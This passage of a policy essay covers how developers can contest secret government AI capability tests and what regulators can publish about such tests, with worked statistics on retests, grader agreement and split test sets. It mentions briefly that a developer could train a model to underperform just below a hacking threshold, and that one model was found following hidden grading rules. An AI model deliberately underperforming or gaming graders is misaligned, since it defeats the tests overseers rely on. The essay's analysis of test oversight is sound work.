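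The lawyers then have to tell their client something without mentioning the waterworks. They might ask permission to report that "a fault in the simulator produced five false successes". Under the EU rules, the advisers have one week from getting access to request a version of a document that they can show the company. The Commission agrees only in exceptional cases, when the company can't defend itself properly without the document. A regulator with a secret test should approve short summaries more readily, because one sentence about a grading fault reveals very little.

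Finally, the order needs penalties. Pickett's lawyers proposed civil and criminal sanctions for anyone who deliberately broke the terms, which could include punishment for contempt of court and, for lawyers, loss of their licence. The European Commission's rules on file access bind the advisers to the terms of disclosure but do not themselves set a penalty for breaking them. After *Detroit Edison*, an American regulator would be wise to have the tribunal make each person directly answerable to it. Automatic liability for accidental breaches is a poor idea, though. Pickett's expert doubted that any expert would accept it, and without an expert the developer would in effect be denied access.

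### The lawyer who can no longer ask questions

Britain's special advocates show the main weakness of cleared counsel. Britain introduced these security-cleared barristers in 1997, first for appeals against deportation on national-security grounds, to represent the interests of people whom the court excludes from the secret part of a case. An advocate can talk freely with the excluded person until reading the secret evidence, but after that generally needs the court's permission to communicate with them about the case.

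This is a serious handicap because the excluded person may be the only one who can answer the evidence. If a secret report places a man at a meeting in Leeds on a day when he was in hospital, neither his advocate nor anyone else who has read the report can ask him where he was.

A developer would have the same problem. Suppose the secret transcripts show that the model often stopped halfway through a task. An engineer at the company might know at once that this happens when a memory setting is too low. The lawyers and their expert may not know that, and describing the behaviour to the engineer may reveal what the task was about.

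In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that terrorism suspects under control orders must be told enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions, even if the detailed evidence stays secret. For an AI test, the equivalent minimum could be to tell the developer the general type of task, the model's settings and the kind of behaviour that counted as a success.

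A regulator can reduce the problem further by having the developer's engineers list every way a test of their model might go wrong before counsel reads anything. The list could include faults such as a wrong version number or a limit that cuts off long answers, and the expert could then check each item in the room. The tribunal could also approve neutral questions in advance, such as "Which settings can make this model stop early?", so that asking one later wouldn't reveal why the expert wanted to know. Neither method helps with a fault that nobody anticipated.

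The EU's approach is less strict than the British one. The company hires its own advisers, and the ban covers only the documents and their contents, so the advisers can discuss the rest of the case with the company. This improves the defence but gives advisers more chances to reveal something secret by accident.

### Who can be the expert?

A lawyer reading the waterworks transcript without an expert might see nothing wrong with "valve open" followed by "task complete", where an expert would ask what opened the valve. The judge in the first stage of the *Detroit Edison* case similarly said that only professionals could properly analyse the aptitude tests. The US Civil Service Commission had also won protective orders that let only lawyers and professional psychologists see its own job tests.

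Psychologists were easy to find outside the power industry, but it is much harder to find someone who understands leading AI models and has never worked for or advised a company that makes them. A rule that excluded everyone with any past connection would leave very few people, some without recent experience.

The EU has stricter rules for the experts it appoints than for those a developer hires. When the Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model, it must consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, and the model's developer can object to the choice. An expert whom the developer hires for a dispute must not be its employee, but the regulation doesn't expressly exclude someone who also advises a rival.

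For three years after the investigation, an outside adviser who takes a job with the developer or a competitor must promptly tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the file. The rule does not stop them from taking the job. An expert who had read 100 hacking tasks would take the same knowledge to a developer as an official who had written them, and should accept the same limits on training or testing models in that subject for a year.

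The most workable rule is probably to exclude anyone who receives money from a developer, owns its shares or is discussing a job there, and to require others to disclose past ties. The regulator could keep a list of approved experts, pay them from the fee that all developers share, and let the developer choose one. This would be close to Detroit Edison's offer, except that neither side would pay the expert.

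### A ladder of disclosure

Most disputes should not need lawyers with security clearance. A regulator can begin by having someone who didn't write the test regrade the result in the regulator's own building. This exposes none of the test, and the regrader might notice the restarting simulator in an afternoon. If the developer still objects, the regulator can disclose more in stages. The table shows what the regulator would have to give up at each stage for the 100-task test.

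| What the developer gets | Errors it can reveal | Tasks it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The score and its margin of error | A result too close to the threshold | None |
| Results by category | An unlikely pattern that suggests a fault in one group of tasks | None, but it shows which subjects the test covers |
| Redacted transcripts | Many grading faults and bad settings | Those it sees, perhaps 10 to 20 |
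| Retired tasks in full | Unclear wording and grading habits that may affect current tasks | None of the current ones |
| Review by cleared counsel and an expert | Almost any fault in the tasks, grading or setup | None if the reviewers keep the secret; up to 100 if they don't |
| A retest on fresh tasks by another body | Bad luck, and faults that only the first test had | 100 new ones |

In the worked example, the category results would give the developer its first clue. Suppose its own tests suggest that the model can solve about four in ten industrial control tasks. A model with that success rate would solve nine out of ten only about once in 600 tries. The developer might be wrong about its model, but it would have a specific reason to ask for those ten transcripts.

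The regulator could black out the assignment, the software and the agent's commands, and leave the times and outcomes. The developer would then see that five sets of valves opened exactly an hour after the start, with no command from the agent just before. That would be enough to expose the fault. The regulator would correct the script and regrade the test, which would give a score of 57. It should then treat all ten tasks as used for that developer, because even a redacted transcript may reveal the subject and the order of the steps. At the prices Barber and Denain found, ten replacements would cost $2,000 to $20,000, before any extra charge for exclusivity.

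If the category results show nothing odd, the regulator could disclose a random sample. With five false successes among the 62, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 87% of the time. One error doesn't prove that the model passed, but it is a good reason to check the rest. The developer shouldn't choose the sample, because it could use a weak complaint to collect the tasks it most wanted to see.

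Retired tasks are useful when the complaint is about how the regulator writes or grades its tests. If last year's waterworks simulator had the same restart fault, outsiders might find it there. Retired tasks don't help if the fault is in one new task, and the regulator can't release those that are still dangerous.

Review by cleared counsel and an expert is best for tasks that the developer must never see, and for faults that redaction would hide. For example, if a task is ambiguous, the expert has to read its exact wording to judge whether the model's answer was reasonable. For tests on biological weapons, the regulator may have to skip the transcripts and go straight to this review.

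### The retest

A retest is the only stage that can correct for bad luck. It is also the closest equivalent to the second drug test that the air traffic controllers never got. Another body should run it, because the regulator that ran the first test has a reason to defend its result. An institute in another country could do this with its own tasks, or the regulator could have a separate organisation hold a spare set. The second body shouldn't reuse the regulator's simulator or settings, or it may repeat the same mistake.

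The regulator also has to make sure it is testing the same model. If the developer has changed the weights since the first test, a lower score may only show that the new version is different. The regulator can check for changes by comparing the weights with a fingerprint taken at the first test. The developer can still submit an improved version, but it should go through the normal process as a new model.

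A retest of the same size can easily be wrong too. The model with a true rate of 57% would again have about a three in ten chance of scoring 60 or more. A retest with 400 fresh tasks would reduce the risk of a wrong result to about one in eight, but it would use up four times as many tasks.

Unlimited retests would favour the developer. A model with a true rate of 65% should be restricted, but it would score below 60% on about one test in eight. With three retests, it would have about a one in three chance of doing so at least once. The regulator should therefore allow one retest and decide beforehand how to combine the results. Pooling the corrected results of both tests is better than keeping only the second, because it uses all the evidence.

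If the suspected danger is serious, restrictions on selling the model should normally apply from the start of the dispute, since the harm may be impossible to undo. The regulator should then respond quickly. It could give the developer the category results immediately, finish its own regrading within a week and complete any expert review within a month. A developer with a good case would still lose some sales, but it wouldn't have to wait a year for someone to find a fault in the test, such as a broken simulator.

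### What applies to voluntary tests

The American rulings on teachers and wind farms protect people and companies from losing something they already have. A company that volunteers for a test usually has only the rights in its agreement. For example, a company that signs NIST's face recognition agreement waives any claim over the test, even though a bad published score can drive away customers.

CAISI's agreements are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell what they let a company see if it disagrees with a result. A good voluntary agreement would give the developer the settings used to test its model and the results in each category before publication, a few weeks to object, and a note of any unresolved disagreement beside the published score. The agreement should also say what happens if officials later want to use the result to restrict the model. The developer should then get the same chance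 to check the result as after a compulsory test, because the consequences are no longer voluntary.

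## What can the public be told about a secret test?

A developer that disputes the result of a secret test can demand some of the evidence, but everyone else learns only what officials decide to publish. In 2026 the US government set up a system for reviewing the most capable AI models before release and told the public almost nothing about it. Much of what it withheld probably would not have helped anyone prepare for a test.

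### Seven pages that stayed secret

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave a group of agencies 60 days to complete two tasks, one of which was to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The process includes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government systems, decides which models reach that threshold.

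The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and help choose those partners. The order does not describe this framework as classified, and it states that the section does not permit a compulsory licence.

Developers had reason to wonder how voluntary the framework was. On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with the directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The department relied on export-control powers that it had never used to restrict access to an AI model, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit over the framework. It lifted the controls on 30 June.

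Also in June, Gizmodo relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluation reports. The instruction is not public. But on 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let the centre resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

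The halt was either partial or short. NIST lists CAISI assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June and 14 August, and CAISI also published its results for Kimi K3. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is still responsible for leading unclassified evaluations of national-security risks.

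Officials finished the framework on time but did not publish it. According to the complaint, an unnamed White House official told Axios on 3 August that the framework's unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials previewed it the next day to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Forlini (2026) confirmed that the White House had no plans to publish it.

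The public knows some of the contents from people who attended those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art". Press reports summarised in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) add that the model would stay in a high-security environment during the review, with a log of its users and limits on access even for the company's own employees. Open models were exempt, although Mitchell heard that this might change.

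Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies on 7 August for the framework's text, the terms and names of those taking part, and the legal basis. It made the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal documents, and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The complaint expressly excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds, so the lawsuit does not seek the test itself.

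The first records arrived in mid-September. They ran to 132 pages, with nearly everything blacked out, and revealed little beyond the involvement of Kratsios and another official, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government, but officials still refused to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

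That refusal came on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter and its index, which lists each withheld record without disclosing its contents. The government found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them in full. One was the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another was a seven-page draft executive order, which the government said was the record covering the legal basis. The other 28, mostly emails to AI companies, identified partners cleared for early access to a model.

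No court appeared to have ruled on the refusal by early November. A judge may want to know why the government withheld the framework partly under an exemption that protects only properly classified information, when the official in August had spoken of it as unclassified. The government may have classified the text later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. The government also withheld all seven pages in full, which is hard to explain unless the framework repeats nothing from the published order.

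### What the security reasons cover

The government warned in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited a 2015 law about sharing information on cyber threats, the confidentiality of internal advice, and the fact that the partners' names came from companies' customer lists. Defenders of the secrecy told Mitchell that the document was still evolving. A Semafor column partly defends the secrecy on the grounds that the review's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do, which could help it attack and defend computer systems, and that any government would want to keep such knowledge private.

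There are good reasons to hide the tasks. A hacking task may contain a working method of attack, and publishing the full set would show which attacks the NSA worries about most.

The case for hiding the threshold is weaker but reasonable. A developer may want a low score, because a covered model can face a delay of up to 30 days. If it knew that a model became covered at 40 tasks out of 100, it could train the model to solve only 38. But a developer could make its model underperform without knowing the exact number, and the order also lets officials share their assessments with developers.

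Few of the critics object to secret tasks. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that officials should hide details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but wants them to publish the evaluation criteria and the definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

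Cato's main argument is that the public can't trust decisions based on secret criteria, because it can't tell an honest decision from one that rewards a company for its political connections or punishes it for offending someone. Cato does not show that this has happened, but argues that nobody could find out if it had. This argument strongly supports publishing the criteria, but it doesn't support publishing any of the tasks.

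Secret criteria can also discourage companies from taking part. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms that were not in the August briefings might not volunteer because they knew too little about what they would be joining. It also reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to release the framework.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on developers' money because their contracts limit outside work. Government agencies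 would still make the final decision, and every test task could stay secret.

The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Publishing a rule such as "operators of power grids may apply" would not help anyone steal a model. A list of companies with early access to a powerful hacking model would, so there is a case for withholding the partners' names until the model is public.

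Test results need more secrecy before a model is released than after. While a model is unreleased, a detailed account of what it can break into could guide attackers and harm the company. Once it is on sale, a success rate reveals much less, and CAISI's figures for Kimi K3 show that a government can publish success rates while keeping some of the tasks private. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses the related question of how to make results useful when outside evaluators get access to AI companies. If the White House announced only that officials had spent 30 days with a model, the public would know that the officials had access but not whether they had tested it well.

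Several developers have seen the American framework, but the public, which has no model to train, has not. If the only aim were to stop developers from preparing for the test, this would be backwards, because developers are the ones who could use the framework to prepare.

### What a regulator can publish

A regulator can describe a secret test in some detail without making it easier to pass. The table lists what the regulator could publish and how to do so without revealing a task.

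| What to publish | What readers can judge from it | How to limit the risk |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures and leaves out | Whether the score has anything to do with the danger | Write "industrial control systems", not "valve controllers" |
| How people wrote and checked the tasks | Whether anyone looked for wrong answers | Leave out examples from tasks in use |
| The number of tasks, by broad subject | Whether the test covers enough ground | Merge very small groups |
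| The margin of error | Whether two models really differ | No real risk |
| How often graders agree | Whether the score depends on who graded it | No real risk |
| Funders, suppliers and their ties to developers | Who had a reason to tilt the test | Name organisations, not individual writers |
| Who has had access | How many people could have leaked it | Give numbers and roles |
| Past exposures | Whether a developer could have prepared | Say how many tasks each developer received, not which |
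| A few sample tasks | Whether the tasks are sensible | Write extra ones for this purpose |
| The rule that links scores to decisions | Whether officials followed it | Keep a classified threshold secret, but name who applies it |

The first row needs evidence as well as a description, as Truong and colleagues argue. For a hacking test, the regulator could give the tasks to experienced security staff and to computing students. If the staff solve 70% and the students solve 15%, the test probably measures hacking skill. If both groups solve 40%, it may mostly measure patience with bad instructions. The regulator can publish those percentages without revealing any tasks.

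Agreement between graders is easy to report in a misleading way. Imagine that two officials each read 100 of a model's answers to dangerous requests and mark every answer as a refusal or as harmful help. They agree on 92, which sounds reassuring. But each official marked 90 answers as refusals, so they would agree on about 82 even if they had marked at random:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A common statistic called Cohen's kappa counts only the agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

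(0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

In the counts behind this figure, each official marked ten of the 100 answers as harmful, but only six were the same answers. They agreed that 86 were refusals and disagreed about the other eight. Depending on how they settle those eight, the model's refusal rate could be anywhere from 86% to 94%. Publishing only "92% agreement" would hide this range, and a regulator could publish the counts without revealing anything about the requests.

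Information about past exposures is most useful when published with the score. A regulator might report that a model passed 93% of 400 tasks, that its developer's systems had already received 60 of them, and that the model also passed 93% of the other 340. Readers could then see that earlier exposure probably made little difference to the score.

Publishing sample tasks weakens the test's secrecy more than publishing anything else on the list, because developers can learn the test's style from them. Three or four samples are enough to show whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair. The writers should produce them the same way as the real tasks, and the regulator should pick them at random, since officials would otherwise be tempted to publish only the best ones.

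The rule for decisions matters most to companies. Theresa Payton, a White House official under George W. Bush, told Mitchell that nobody had a good understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box". If the threshold must stay secret, the regulator can still publish who makes the decision, how long it takes and how a developer can object. It can also report each year how many models it reviewed and how many it designated. If only three companies submitted models, even these totals might identify them, so the regulator may need to combine two years of figures.

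### ARC Prize's policy and its academic panel

The ARC Prize Foundation already publishes much of what the table lists, including its donors, its conflict-of-interest rules, the size of each set, its testing conditions and the risk that its semi-private tasks have leaked.

Three outside academics review the testing policy. Outside review is useful because the foundation takes money from companies whose models it tests, and because an outsider may notice a weak rule that the staff have become used to. A regulator could set up a similar panel cheaply, and its members could judge whether the rules were fair without seeing any secret tasks.

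The panel does not check every result, so it could approve the policy without learning that the staff had set up one model badly or that a provider had broken its promise not to store the tasks. Readers can't check these things either. The foundation at first refused to test Claude Fable 5 and later tested it, but its results page doesn't give the terms of the test, though one more line would have been enough to state them.

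For tests that can keep a model off the market, a panel should be able to inspect results as well as rules. A regulator that runs 20 tests a year could let the panel pick four at random after publication and examine the records. Each test would have a one in five chance of a full check, and staff would not know in advance which ones to prepare with special care. The reviewers would have to read the tasks in those four tests, so they would need the same security precautions as other outside experts.

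### Results that nobody else can repeat

Scientists normally trust a result more after someone else has repeated it. Anyone who doubts a score on a public benchmark can download the tasks, run the model and look for mistakes. R40 Research was able to discover that Kimi K3.1 Pro was following hidden grading rules only because its researchers could edit the tasks and watch what the model did. With a private test, only the people who hold the tasks can do this. Cato similarly complains that independent scholars have no way to verify the White House framework.

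Outsiders can check part of the work if the model has open weights. For example, another laboratory could download Kimi K3 and repeat the public benchmarks that CAISI used. Matching scores would give it some reason to trust that CAISI had also set up the private tests properly, but would not show whether the private tasks themselves were good.

A regulator can extend this idea to closed models by publishing half of its test. Google's FACTS Grounding, released in December 2024, measures whether a model's answers stick to a document it is given. Google published 860 of the 1,719 tasks and kept the other 859 private. Anyone can run the public half and compare the result with the official one to check the software, the settings and the graders.

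The two halves are also large enough to compare with each other. If a model gets about 77% of the tasks right, chance alone rarely produces a gap of more than 4 points between the halves. With 50 public and 50 private tasks, chance could produce a gap of about 16 points, so splitting a small test is much less useful.

FACTS Grounding ranks models by the average of their scores on its public and private halves. If a developer trained on the public tasks and gained 10 points on them, its average would rise by 5 points. A regulator should instead report the two scores separately and base its decision on the private one. Splitting a test also doesn't remove conflicts of interest. Google holds the private half of FACTS Grounding and also makes models in the ranking.

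Another partial answer is a second custodian, an independent body that holds its own copy of the test and reruns it. The research centres proposed by the Federation of American Scientists could do this for a classified test. A rerun would catch a mistake in how the first body set up the model, but not an error in the answer key, because both runs would use the same key. If the second custodian writes its own tasks, it can catch both kinds of error, but the comparison is less precise because chance affects which tasks end up in each set. Scores of 62% and 55% on two sets of 100 tasks could easily differ by chance alone. Either way, more people have access to secret tasks and could leak them.

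Outside experts can also review the tasks without running any model. Suppose they check a random 50 of a regulator's 400 tasks. If 20 of the 400 are faulty, the experts will find at least one faulty task about 94% of the time. If they find none, they can be fairly confident that the test isn't full of errors, as FrontierMath was before its corrections, but they can't rule out that as many as 21 tasks are faulty. Whether that is good enough depends on how close the model's score was to the threshold.

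These measures all replace a check that anyone could make with one that only a few chosen people can make. Most of the loss is temporary for harmless tasks, because the regulator can publish them after retiring them. The loss may be permanent for tests on weapons or hacking, so the choice of reviewers matters more there. The regulator should not be the only one to choose the reviewers. They should publish their own short statement of how many tasks they read, how many they found faulty and whether any of them disagreed with the result. Officials could remove dangerous details from that statement but should not be able to change its conclusions.
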